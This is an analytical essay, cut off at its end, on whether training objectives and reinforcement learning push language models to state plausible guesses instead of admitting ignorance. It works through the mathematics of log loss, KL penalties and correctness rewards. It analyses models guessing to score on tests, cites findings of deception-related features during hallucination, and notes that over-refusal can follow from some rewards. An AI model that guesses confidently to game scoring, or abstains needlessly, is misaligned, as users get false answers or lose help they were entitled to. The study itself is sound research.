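# Does reinforcement learning make language models prefer a plausible answer to "I don't know"?

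## The claim and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. When a model lacks the fact it needs to answer a question, it often gives a specific, fluent and false answer where a careful person would say "I don't know". Researchers call this kind of plausible, confidently stated falsehood a hallucination. A common explanation is that training favours the most likely text, which is a plausible answer, and that reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model receives rewards for what it writes, makes the habit worse.

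In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary of the paper, lists three possible outcomes for such a question: accurate responses, errors and abstentions. A date picked at random has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. An abstention is any response that declines to give an answer, whether or not it uses the words "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and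 got three different wrong expansions. Asking for more context would have counted as an abstention, and a reliable human assistant might well have done so.

### How a model learns and how it answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A text's likelihood under the model is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products quickly become tiny, so practitioners work with their logarithms. The log loss, also called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood of the actual text. If the three tokens of an answer get probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the likelihood is 0.18 and the log loss is about 1.7. If each token had a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.3. Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting the model to lower this loss across all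 the training text. Nothing in the process marks a statement as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model gets only examples of fluent language and has to approximate their overall distribution.

Decoding is the procedure that produces an answer from a model's probability distribution over texts. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, while greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Neither necessarily returns the mode, the single most probable complete output, so "the most likely completion" can be ambiguous. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 20 per cent and spreads the other 80 per cent evenly over the 365 dates, at about 0.2 per cent each. "I don't know" is the mode, but sampling yields a date four times in five. Greedy decoding can yield a date too. If the model writes the day first, as two digits with one token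 each, 120 of the 365 dates begin with "1". That token then has a probability of about 26 per cent, higher than that of the first word of "I don't know".

A base model also doesn't reliably answer questions. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that it may answer a question, add more questions, or remark that the question is important, since all of these follow questions in ordinary text. Developers therefore continue training the model on demonstrations, which pair a question or instruction with a good response that a person wrote. This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining but different text.

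In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response instead of imitating a given answer. A scoring mechanism gives the response a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Much depends on the source of the reward. A preference reward is a score predicted by a second model trained on human or AI comparisons of responses. A correctness reward is 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for anything else, including abstentions.

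If training maximises reward alone, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on the few texts that tie for first place. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this drawback distribution collapse. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times the divergence between the model and a reference model, normally the model before this training. The coefficient β sets how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference.

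### The claim, step by step

The argument circulates without a canonical author. In its strongest form it has three steps:

1. Optimising any reasonable loss selects the most likely completion of the text.
2. When the model cannot answer a question, the most likely completion is a plausible-sounding answer and not an abstention.
3. Reinforcement learning against a likelihood-based loss strengthens this preference, so more training makes admissions of ignorance rarer.

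A clear version of the first two steps appears in *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025), a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A lawyer drafting a brief cites real cases and never stops to say that he doesn't know the case law. A model that imitates the lawyer without knowing the cases gets closest to the real text by inventing citations in the right form. Writing "I don't know the precedent" would match that text less closely, even if the user would much prefer it. On this view, telling the model to admit ignorance doesn't help, because it then imitates a lawyer who is willing to admit ignorance but happens to know the case.

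Log loss measures how much probability a model gave to the text that occurred. A model that always output "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but it would do very badly on log loss because it would leave no probability for anything else that people write. Log loss therefore selects for a whole distribution rather than a particular completion, which isn't true of every objective. Kalai and colleagues also argue that the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language, whether or not it writes one word at a time.

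The legal brief is a favourable example for the claim that plausible answers are likelier than abstentions, because briefs rarely contain abstentions. Interviews and forum replies often do, and a model that fits such text well should give "I don't know" a fair share of the probability. The likeliest completion therefore depends on the genre and the question, and no theorem about losses can settle it. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model will hallucinate even if its training text contains no errors and plenty of abstentions.

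An input-related answer is a response on the subject of the question and in the form it asks for, whether or not it is true. "15 June" is an input-related answer to any question that asks for a birthday, but "I don't know" and a list of further questions are not. Nobody disputes that a model trained on text will prefer a date to a recipe here, since dates follow such questions and recipes don't. The argument depends on the separate claim that the model will also prefer a date to "I don't know", and showing that training favours relevant text does not establish this.

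### Unanswerable questions and unknown answers

"Cannot answer" covers two situations. In the first, the question is unanswerable because nobody could settle it from the information available, such as who will win an election in 2090, or what an acronym means when several readings fit and the user gives no context. In the second, an answer is available but this particular model doesn't have it. A question about an obscure birthday can be either kind. Kalai and colleagues count unlisted birthdays as unanswerable, but if one obituary printed the date, a model could have learned it and may or may not have retained it.

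Sometimes a model answers incorrectly even though the question contains all the information it needs. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D.

The distinction matters for training. "I don't know" is the right response to an unanswerable question for any model, so a developer can write it into the demonstrations. Where an answer exists, the right response depends on what the model knows, which the developer mostly can't tell. Goldberg notes that one can teach a model never to answer questions about people, but that this is a weak proxy for abstaining when the answer is unknown. OpenAI similarly points out that a small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in it, whereas a model that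 knows some has to estimate its confidence. An experiment in which a model learns to decline unanswerable questions is weak evidence about cases like the birthday in the obituary, because the model may only have learned to recognise a type of question.

### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

People who agree that pretraining produces guesses disagree about the effect of later training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on his joint work with Kalai, Vempala argues that post-training (everything after pretraining) encourages hallucination because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. His conclusion is close to that of the third step, but his reason is different, because he blames the scoring and likelihood plays no part in his argument. The paper behind the talk devotes its longest part to pretraining, and its discussion of post-training centres on the benchmarks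 developers use to compare models. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Even if benchmarks give developers an incentive to build models that guess, that incentive is not a measured effect of reinforcement learning on a model.

Goldberg holds the opposite view, which he takes from a talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argues that demonstrations teach a model to make things up, because they train it to produce the written answer whether or not it knows the fact. Schulman also counted "pattern completion behavior" among the causes of hallucination, The Decoder reported. Under reinforcement learning, Goldberg argues, invented answers score badly because they are usually wrong, so the model eventually learns to rely on its knowledge or abstain. He cautions that the trainer has no abstentions to reward if the model never says "I don't know", and that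 a model that does say it may come to overuse it. He suggests a high reward for correct answers, a medium-low reward for abstentions and a strongly negative one for errors, a scheme now known as a ternary reward.

Vempala and Goldberg disagree less than they seem to. Goldberg's argument works if a wrong answer scores lower than an abstention. Under a correctness reward, a wrong answer and an abstention both score 0, but a guess has some chance of scoring 1, so the model has an incentive to guess.

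In *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (March 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander presents a popular version of a related view. He compares a model to a pupil who fills in bubble C when he doesn't know the answer. Training rewards right guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones, so the best strategy is always to guess, and models continue to do so in ordinary use. He thinks we need to explain why models sometimes don't hallucinate, and he credits companies with reducing the rate in post-training. He thus accepts something like the first two steps but reverses the third. He also cites findings that features related to deception are active while a model hallucinates. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) makes a similar argument about Claude. It says that having to guess the next word every time gives a model an incentive to hallucinate, and that later training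 counters this with fair but imperfect success.

Alexander's exam fits a correctness reward better than it fits pretraining. Under log loss, a model assigns a probability to every surname that could follow "Mr." instead of committing to one guess. If it puts nearly all the probability on "Smith", it incurs a large loss each time the text has another name. Pretraining therefore penalizes misplaced confidence, but it gives no separate credit for abstaining, because "I don't know" is one more string of tokens that may or may not come next.

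### What "against a likelihood-based loss" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the third step, which fits at least three different arrangements.

Taken literally, it means that the reward is itself a likelihood. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) studies such rewards. The model writes out some reasoning, and its reward is the log-probability that it then gives to a reference answer from the data. It need not write its own answer. A variant uses the plain probability instead, which equals the average reward that sampled answers would earn if they were scored on whether they matched the reference. Both rewards favour whatever the reference contains, so they favour abstaining if the reference is "I don't know". Other methods use no reference and reward a model's confidence in its own output, and for these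 the concern that guesses will reinforce themselves is better founded. The relevant evidence for this reading is the mathematics of such rewards, together with experiments that train models on them and count abstentions before and after. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report success rates and the probability of reference answers, which are only indirect evidence.

On a looser reading, the reward is something else, such as human approval, and likelihood enters through the KL penalty, which ties the model to a reference model that learned by log loss. The penalty is smallest when the two models match. If the reference model abstains on a fifth of obscure birthdays, the penalty discourages both a rise and a fall in that figure. It can preserve a preference for plausible answers but can't strengthen one, so any strengthening has to come from the reward. The formula for the best model under a penalty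 is informative here, and so are experiments with preference rewards, which show whether the people comparing answers prefer a confident answer to an honest abstention.

Or the phrase may mean only that reinforcement learning comes after likelihood training, with no likelihood term in the reward and no penalty. The starting model then determines which responses are scored, and the reward determines which of those are reinforced. The best evidence comes from experiments that hold the starting model fixed and vary the reward, especially the score for abstaining. Comparisons of released models before and after post-training are also relevant but harder to interpret, because developers add demonstrations and change the data in the same stage, and any of these could shift how often a model abstains.

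## What each loss or reward selects, worked out mathematically

The first step of the claim, that every reasonable loss selects the most likely completion, can be checked mathematically. For each loss or reward, we can work out which model would score best and how often that model would abstain. This assumes that training reaches the best possible score and that the model can represent any distribution. Neither is true of real training, but the result still shows the direction in which an objective pushes the model.

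We use one example for all the objectives. Someone asks for the birthday of an obscure person. In ordinary text, the reply to such questions is "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time and a date the other 70 per cent, with the dates spread evenly over 365 days. The base model has learned these proportions exactly, so it gives each date a probability of 0.70/365, or about 0.19 per cent. It has no information about which date is right. We first assume that there is only one way to write an abstention and one way to write each date.

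### Log loss and other proper scoring rules

Write p(y) for the share of ordinary text in which the reply is y, and q(y) for the probability that a model gives to y. The model's average log loss is then

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y), is the entropy of the text, which does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)). It is never negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, so Σ p(y) ln(q(y)/p(y)) is at most Σ q(y) − Σ p(y), which cannot exceed 0. The divergence is 0 only if q(y) = p(y) for every reply, so the model with the lowest log loss reproduces the whole distribution. In the example it abstains 30 per cent of the time, as people do.

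Abstaining more or less often than in the text raises the loss. The model that copies the text has an average loss of 4.74. One that abstains 98.5 per cent of the time and spreads the remaining probability over the dates has a loss of 7.09, and one that abstains only 1 per cent of the time has a loss of 5.52. A model that always gave the single most likely reply would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to replies that do occur. Log loss is the standard pretraining loss, so the first step of the claim fails for the most important objective it is meant to cover.

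Log loss is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probabilities. The Brier score is another. It adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, counting the reply that occurred as 1 and every other reply as 0. Its expected value is

Σ (q(y) − p(y))² + Σ p(y)(1 − p(y))

The second sum doesn't depend on the model, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The Brier score therefore selects the same model as log loss, although it penalizes mistakes differently during training.

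Some natural-looking scores are not proper. One is the probability that the model gave to the reply that occurred, without the logarithm. Its expected value is Σ p(y) q(y), which the model maximises by putting all its probability on the reply with the largest p(y). In the example, always abstaining earns 0.30, whereas matching the text's distribution earns 0.091.

The two rewards that Kwiatkowski and colleagues study, the log-probability of a reference answer and its plain probability, differ in the same way. If the references for similar questions vary as the replies do here, and we ignore the reasoning that comes before the answer, the log-probability reward selects a model that abstains 30 per cent of the time, while the plain-probability reward selects one that always abstains. Both are likelihood rewards in the ordinary sense, so we can't tell from that label alone whether the best model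 gives each answer as often as the references do or always gives the most common one.

### Losses that select the mode

The 0-1 loss applies to a finished text instead of a forecast. It is 0 if the output matches the text that occurred and 1 if it doesn't. The expected loss from writing y is 1 − p(y), so the best output is the mode. Always writing "I don't know" gives an expected loss of 0.70, and always writing the same date gives about 0.998. Sampling from the base model gives 0.909, because a sampled reply matches an independent human reply 9.1 per cent of the time.

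The first step of the claim is true of this loss, but the second is false in the example, because the model's most probable answer is an abstention even though sampling from the same model produces a date 70 per cent of the time.

Trauger and Tewari (2025), in *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs*, worked out which decoding procedure suits which goal, assuming that the model has learned the true distribution of text. If the goal is to mimic human writing, random sampling is right for every distribution. If the goal is to match one particular text, any procedure that sometimes returns something other than the best output is suboptimal, so randomness never helps. They associate the first goal with creative generation and the second with information retrieval, and recommend choosing the procedure based on what the user wants.

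A question about a birthday is a request for information, but the procedure for retrieval would return "I don't know" because Trauger and Tewari's losses measure agreement with the text that people write rather than with the facts. A mode-seeking procedure also has no special tendency to produce answers.

The mode can also be very hard to find. Trauger and Tewari prove that a procedure with access only to next-token probabilities may, in the worst case, have to examine almost every possible sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. Greedy decoding avoids this search but can miss the best output. Trauger and Tewari simulated greedy decoding, and variants that look a few tokens ahead, on small random chains of up to eight states, using a loss that counts wrong tokens. These procedures missed the best output about 10 per cent of the time, even on short sequences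 with sharply peaked probabilities. Korbak and colleagues also note that the single most likely output is often of poor quality.

### Estimating a distribution and predicting a response

*What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) describes the same divide as one between distribution estimation, where a model should reproduce the frequencies in its data, and response prediction, where it should return the one output that scores best. If a coin lands heads more often than tails, a model estimating the distribution should give heads its actual frequency, but a model predicting the next toss should say heads every time.

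Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse how often a model generates an answer with how confident it is in that answer. Suppose a model has one candidate for a birth date, and it is 60 per cent likely to be right. If the aim is accuracy, the model should give that date every time it is asked. A model that gave it 60 per cent of the time would be less accurate. How often a model generates an answer is therefore a poor guide to its confidence. Wagner and Abend make the same criticism of a proof that calibrated models must hallucinate, which is related to the later theorems on pretraining errors, because it assumes that a model's answers should follow the frequencies.

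In their discussion of surveys, they imagine a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in proportion to American opinion: 80 per cent round, 10 per cent flat and 10 per cent "I'm not sure". The model has ample evidence that Earth is round, so its "I'm not sure" answers reflect the ignorance of the people who wrote the text it copies. Log loss can produce the right share of abstentions without placing them on the questions that the model itself can't answer.

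The two tasks can also lead to the same behaviour. If a text consists of predictions by people who had already chosen their best answer, a model that fits it by log loss will put nearly all its probability on the best answer. Similarly, if experts write the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and never decline a question, the fitted model will seldom decline one either. Both results come from the text rather than from the loss selecting a mode. Under the same loss, demonstrations with well-placed abstentions would train the model to abstain.

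### How the wording changes the mode

People can decline to answer in many ways, such as "I don't know", "I'm not sure" or "I can't find a record of that". Suppose the 30 per cent probability of abstaining is split evenly over 200 wordings. Each wording then has a probability of 0.15 per cent, less than the 0.19 per cent of each date. The model abstains as often as before, but its mode is now a date, with all 365 dates tied. This happens whenever there are at least 157 wordings.

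Wagner and Abend handle this problem by mapping every text to the event it describes and adding up the probabilities of all texts with the same meaning. One can go further and group replies by kind. With 200 wordings, the most likely completion then depends on what counts as one completion:

| What counts as one completion | Most likely completion | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| An exact text | Any one date | 0.19% |
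| A meaning | An abstention | 30% |
| A kind of reply | A date | 70% |

Someone who says that a plausible answer is the most likely completion may mean any of these. Models and training procedures compute likelihood for exact texts, so the top row applies to the 0-1 loss and to rewards based on likelihood.

An even split over 200 wordings is an extreme case. If "I don't know" had 10 per cent of the probability and 199 other wordings shared the remaining 20 per cent, the mode would again be an abstention. Dates also vary in form. With the even split, if the model is equally likely to write "15 June" and "June 15", each version has about 0.10 per cent, and each of the 200 abstentions is more probable than any written date. The mode can change even if the probability of each day and the total probability of abstaining stay the same.

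Greedy decoding can again depart from the mode. Suppose all 200 abstentions begin with the token "I", and dates begin with a two-digit day, with one token per digit. The first token is then "I" with a probability of 30 per cent, ahead of "1" at 23 per cent. Greedy decoding therefore produces an abstention, even though the most probable complete text is a date.

### The best model under a KL penalty

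Let r(y) be the reward for writing y. Without a KL penalty, maximising the average reward leads to distribution collapse, in which the model puts all its probability on the texts with the highest r(y). Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training had explored every possible text.

With a KL penalty of strength β, and with the base model p as the reference, training instead maximises

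Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖p)

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof of what the best model is. Define a target distribution

T(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ p(y) exp(r(y)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln T(y) − β ln p(y) + β ln Z. When one puts this expression into the objective, the terms in ln p(y) cancel and leave

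β ln Z − β KL(q‖T)

The first term is the same for every model. The second term is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only if q equals T, so T is the unique best model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by setting the objective's derivative to zero.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The base model is the prior belief about which text to write, exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence that the reward supplies, and T is the revised belief. For the birthday question, if every date earns the same reward, the rule becomes very simple:

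new odds of a date = old odds × exp((reward for a date − reward for abstaining)/β)

Before training, the odds of giving a date rather than abstaining are 7 to 3. If the two rewards are equal, the odds stay the same for any β. When β is small, even a small difference in reward can change the odds a great deal. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 for dates raises their share from 70 to about 95 per cent, and the same advantage for abstaining lowers it to 24 per cent. The calculation holds for any reward, including a preference reward, where the effect depends on which answer raters favour and by how much.

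Korbak and colleagues point out that, on the Bayesian view, fine-tuning can fail because the target is wrong or because training approximates it badly. They also argue that the divergence explains more of the method's success than reward maximisation does, because reinforcement learning without a penalty degenerates, while some methods that minimise a divergence work well without being reinforcement learning.

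T is better treated as a guide to practice than as a forecast, for several reasons. Dymetman notes that some recent work drops the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cautions that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point. It adds that the formal result probably doesn't extend to early stopping.

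When the model can't represent T exactly, the direction of the KL divergence also matters. Pretraining minimises KL(p‖q), which heavily penalises a model for giving too little probability to anything that occurs in the text. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(q‖T), which penalises omissions less. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the first behaviour mode covering and the second mode seeking. The modes are peaks of T, which already includes the reward, and they need not be the most likely completions under the base model, so the term "mode seeking" doesn't by itself support the claim.

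Dymetman illustrates the effect with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One model nearly copies the base model's proportions among the correct outputs and is right 93 per cent of the time. Another puts 88 per cent of its probability on a single output and is right 98 per cent of the time. When β is small enough, the objective ranks the second model higher. Lowering the penalty can therefore make a limited model repeat a few answers, even though the ideal target stays as varied.

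### Likelihood as the reward

In the most literal version of the claim's third step, the reward is the log-likelihood of the reply under the base model, r(y) = ln p(y). "I don't know" earns −1.20 and each date earns −6.26. Without a penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the base model's most likely reply, as under the 0-1 loss, so it always says "I don't know".

With a penalty, exp(r(y)/β) becomes p(y) to the power 1/β, and therefore

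T(y) is proportional to p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use this reward as a simple model of training without outside feedback, and they call its effect sharpening. Replies that were already probable become more so, and the rest become less probable. As β approaches zero, the exponent grows without limit and the optimal language model converges on the reply that was most probable to begin with.

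At β = 1 the exponent is 2, so each probability is squared and then rescaled. The square for "I don't know" is 0.30², or 0.09, and the squares for the 365 dates add up to 365 × (0.70/365)², or about 0.0013. After rescaling, the model abstains about 98.5 per cent of the time. It mostly invented dates before reinforcement learning on likelihood and rarely does so afterwards, which is the opposite of what the third step predicts.

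If the abstention is split over 200 equally likely wordings, the result reverses. The squared probabilities of the abstentions now add up to 0.00045, while those of the dates still add up to 0.0013. The best model gives a date about 75 per cent of the time, up from 70, so the third step is right in this setting. A stronger reward relative to the penalty makes the effect larger, and at β = 0.1 the model gives a date about 96 per cent of the time.

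Whether the reward increases or reduces abstention depends on the probabilities of individual texts, not on the total probability of each kind of reply. When all the abstentions are equally probable and so are all the dates, the reward increases abstention if each abstention is more probable than each date, and reduces it otherwise. If each date is written in two equally likely forms, the share of dates falls to about 60 per cent, even with 200 wordings for the abstention. If "I don't know" keeps 10 per cent and the other 199 wordings share 20 per cent, abstention rises to about 88 per cent. The third step therefore depends on an empirical fact about phrasing, which its proponents would have to measure.

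Huang and colleagues emphasise that sharpening whole replies differs from sharpening individual tokens. Low-temperature sampling, a common setting in chatbots, raises each next-token probability to a power and rescales at every step. If every abstention begins with "I" and every date with a two-digit day, as before, squaring the probabilities token by token gives an abstention about 38 per cent of the time, whether abstentions have one wording or 200. Squaring the probabilities of whole replies gave 98.5 per cent with one wording and about 25 per cent with 200. Trauger and Tewari prove that token-by-token temperature scaling reproduces the original distribution only if that distribution is uniform or deterministic.

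So far the likelihood has come from a fixed base model. If the reward is instead the log-likelihood under the model in training, its average value is minus the entropy of the model's own replies. The maximum is zero, and any model that always writes the same text reaches it. A model that always says "15 June" and one that always says "I don't know" both reach this maximum, so the outcome depends on the starting model and the path of training. Both guesses and abstentions can reinforce themselves under this reward.

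### Why a correctness reward never favours abstaining

Kalai and colleagues prove in their *Nature* paper that abstaining is never optimal under the kind of grading that a correctness reward uses. In their Observation 1, a test-taker chooses from a finite set of possible replies. The grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other reply. The test-taker doesn't know which replies will score 1 but has some beliefs about it.

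Whichever grader applies, some reply scores 1, so the replies' probabilities of scoring 1 must add up to at least 1. Since there are finitely many replies, at least one has a probability above zero, and so an expected score above zero. An abstention has an expected score of zero, so that reply must be a guess, and every abstention is strictly worse than that guess.

The proof sets no minimum for how confident the model must be or how likely its answer is to be correct. A date with a 1 in 365 chance of being correct still has a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof does require that the grader accept some answer. If a question has no acceptable answer and every reply scores 0, guessing and abstaining tie. If the reference answer is that nobody can know, abstaining scores 1 and the observation doesn't apply.

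In the birthday example, each date has an expected reward of 1/365, or about 0.0027. Without a KL penalty, many models tie for the highest expected reward, and none of them abstains. Dymetman shows that under a reward of 0 or 1, every distribution over the top-scoring outputs earns the same expected reward. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) shows that the tied models include ones that put all their probability on one output. By the same reasoning, a model that answered "1 January" to every question about an obscure birthday would score as well as one that picked dates at random.

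With a KL penalty, the formula for T gives the following shares:

| β | Replies that are dates |
|---|---|
| No reward, only the base model | 70% |
| 0.1 | 71% |
| 0.01 | 75% |
| 0.001 | 97% |

Abstention becomes less likely at every value of β. Its new probability is the old one divided by Z, and Z exceeds 1 whenever any reply has a chance of earning a reward. On a hopeless question the fall is slight unless the penalty is very weak, because a guess has only a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Abstention falls much more when the model has partial knowledge. Suppose the base model puts the whole 70 per cent on one date that is right half the time. At β = 0.1, the best model then gives that date 99.7 per cent of the time and almost never abstains.

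These figures assume that training covers many obscure people whom the model can't tell apart, so any given date is right for about one in 365 of them. If the model is instead trained repeatedly on one person, the true date earns a reward of 1 every time, and at β = 0.1 the best model learns to give it about 98 per cent of the time. The same correctness reward can therefore remove hallucinations on questions in the training set while encouraging guesses on questions whose answers the model hasn't learned.

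Dymetman also works out the limit as β approaches zero for any reward of 0 or 1. The best model becomes what he calls the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to outputs that score 1, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If only the true birthday scores 1, the filtered model always gives the true birthday. If every reply that isn't false scores 1, abstentions also pass the filter. The base model abstains 30 per cent of the time and gives the true date only 0.19 per cent of the time, so the filtered model abstains 99.4 per cent of the time. This reward gives a correct answer no more credit than an abstention, so it easily leads to over-refusal, in which a model abstains on questions it could have answered correctly.

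### Error penalties and Chow's threshold

Separating these cases requires a ternary reward. Let a correct answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a probability c of being right, its expected score is

c − L(1 − c)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than L/(1 + L). Below that point abstaining scores better, and at the point itself the two tie. The rule bears the name of C. K. Chow, whose 1970 paper on recognition systems Kalai and colleagues cite as a source of the classic approach. They used four penalties in their own experiment:

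| Penalty L for a wrong answer | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty, the threshold is zero, as in Observation 1. A model that is 60 per cent sure of a birthday should answer when L is 1 and abstain when L is 3. More generally, if a correct answer scores A, an abstention B and an error C, with B between A and C, the threshold is (B − C)/(A − C). Goldberg's scheme therefore sets a specific confidence threshold once someone chooses the scores.

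In the birthday example, a penalty of 1 gives each date an expected reward of about −0.995. At β = 0.01 the model almost never gives a date, and at β = 0.1 dates make up about 0.01 per cent of replies. Any penalty L above 1/364, or about 0.0027, is enough to make training favour abstaining. When the model has no information about a question, a correctness reward favours guessing so weakly that almost any penalty for errors outweighs it.

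Kalai and colleagues point out that a test designer can achieve the same thing by rewarding abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores L/(1 + L) and an error scores 0, the threshold is the same. The two schemes are interchangeable for a test-taker who maximises the expected score, since one is a rescaled version of the other.

Under a KL penalty, rescaling the rewards changes the result. With β = 1, 46 per cent of replies still give a date if an error loses one point, but 59 per cent do if an abstention earns half a point instead. The second scheme has smaller gaps between its scores, so it changes the model less, and β would have to be halved to match the first. Two experiments with the same threshold may therefore produce different amounts of abstention, even if both reach their optimum.

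A KL penalty also makes the switch from abstaining to answering gradual. When the chance of being right equals the threshold, answering and abstaining earn the same expected reward, so the odds of answering stay where the base model had them. The odds rise as that chance increases and fall as it decreases, more steeply when β is small. The formula also assumes that the model can tell its 60 per cent cases from its 20 per cent cases, which gradient training can fail to achieve.

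### The objectives that fit the claim

The claim's first step speaks of "any reasonable loss", and the objectives differ too much for that. This is how often the best model gives a date under each of them, when there is one wording for an abstention and when there are 200:

| Objective | Dates, one wording | Dates, 200 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss or Brier score | 70% | 70% |
| 0-1 loss, or likelihood reward without a KL penalty | 0% | 100% |
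| Likelihood reward, β = 1 | 1.5% | 75% |
| Correctness reward without a KL penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Correctness reward with an error penalty of 1, without a KL penalty | 0% | 0% |

Only the second row fits the first step as worded, because it is the only row where the objective selects the most likely text. Whether that text is a date depends on the wording, so these objectives support the whole claim only if abstentions are individually less probable than answers. That may be true of some models and some questions, but it doesn't follow from the use of likelihood.

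A correctness reward produces the predicted behaviour most reliably, but for a different reason. It selects a date because abstaining earns nothing. Without a KL penalty, it would select one even if the base model abstained 99 per cent of the time and gave each date a very low probability.

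## Why a model trained by imitation guesses

The birthday example assumed a base model that had learned how often people reply with a date, but not which date is right. Kalai and colleagues prove that log loss pushes real models towards this state when the training text contains facts that follow no pattern. Their proof covers only pretraining, so it explains how wrong answers arise before any reinforcement learning.

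*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference between predicting text and stating facts with an invented sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard. But a model that uses the same probabilities to write such sentences from scratch will nearly always describe lunches that never happened. Kalai and Vempala note that the model is also unlikely to break off a sentence with a retraction such as "actually never mind, I have no idea" if its training text has no such retractions.

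### Writing answers and judging them

The proof compares writing answers with judging them. It divides the plausible responses to a question into valid ones and errors. For a birthday, the valid responses are the true date and "I don't know", and the errors are the other 364 dates. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. It then considers a test in which the task is to label each response to a question valid or invalid. Half the responses are drawn from the training distribution, so they are all valid, and the other half are randomly chosen errors.

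Any language model can take this test. Let K be the number of errors available for a question, or the smallest such number if questions differ. We label a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − k/K − δ

- The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error when someone asks it a question.
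- The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model labels wrongly.
- The number k is the most valid responses that any question has. For birthdays k/K is 2/364, or about 0.5 per cent, and it is small whenever wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones.
- The term δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution that those same responses make up.

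The proof treats responses above and below the cutoff separately. Above the cutoff, the model misclassifies every error as valid. For a given question, each of these errors appears in the test with probability at most 1/(2K), but the model writes it with probability above 1/K. The model's error rate above the cutoff is therefore at least twice its misclassification rate there.

Below the cutoff, the mislabelled items are valid responses. Since valid responses make up half the test, twice the misclassification rate here equals m, the share of the training distribution that lies below the cutoff. The model gives at least m − δ of its probability to responses below the cutoff, by the definition of δ. Valid responses can account for at most k/K of that, because there are at most k of them and each has probability at most 1/K. The rest, at least m − δ − k/K, must fall on errors. Adding the parts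 above and below the cutoff gives the bound.

We can check the bound on the birthday example. Suppose every date in the text is correct, so that a reply about a given person is the true date 70 per cent of the time and "I don't know" 30 per cent of the time. The base model gives each date a probability of 0.19 per cent, which is below the cutoff of 1/364, or 0.27 per cent. It therefore labels every date invalid, including the true one. A model that always abstains labels the items in the same way but has a very different δ:

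| | Base model | Model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the misclassification rate | 70% | 70% |
| k/K | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| δ | 0% | 70% |
| Lowest error rate the bound allows | 69.5% | 0% |
| Actual error rate | 69.8% | 0% |

Both models are equally bad at judging dates. The model that always abstains avoids errors only by abstaining much more often than abstentions appear in the text, and δ measures that difference.

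### Why log loss keeps δ small

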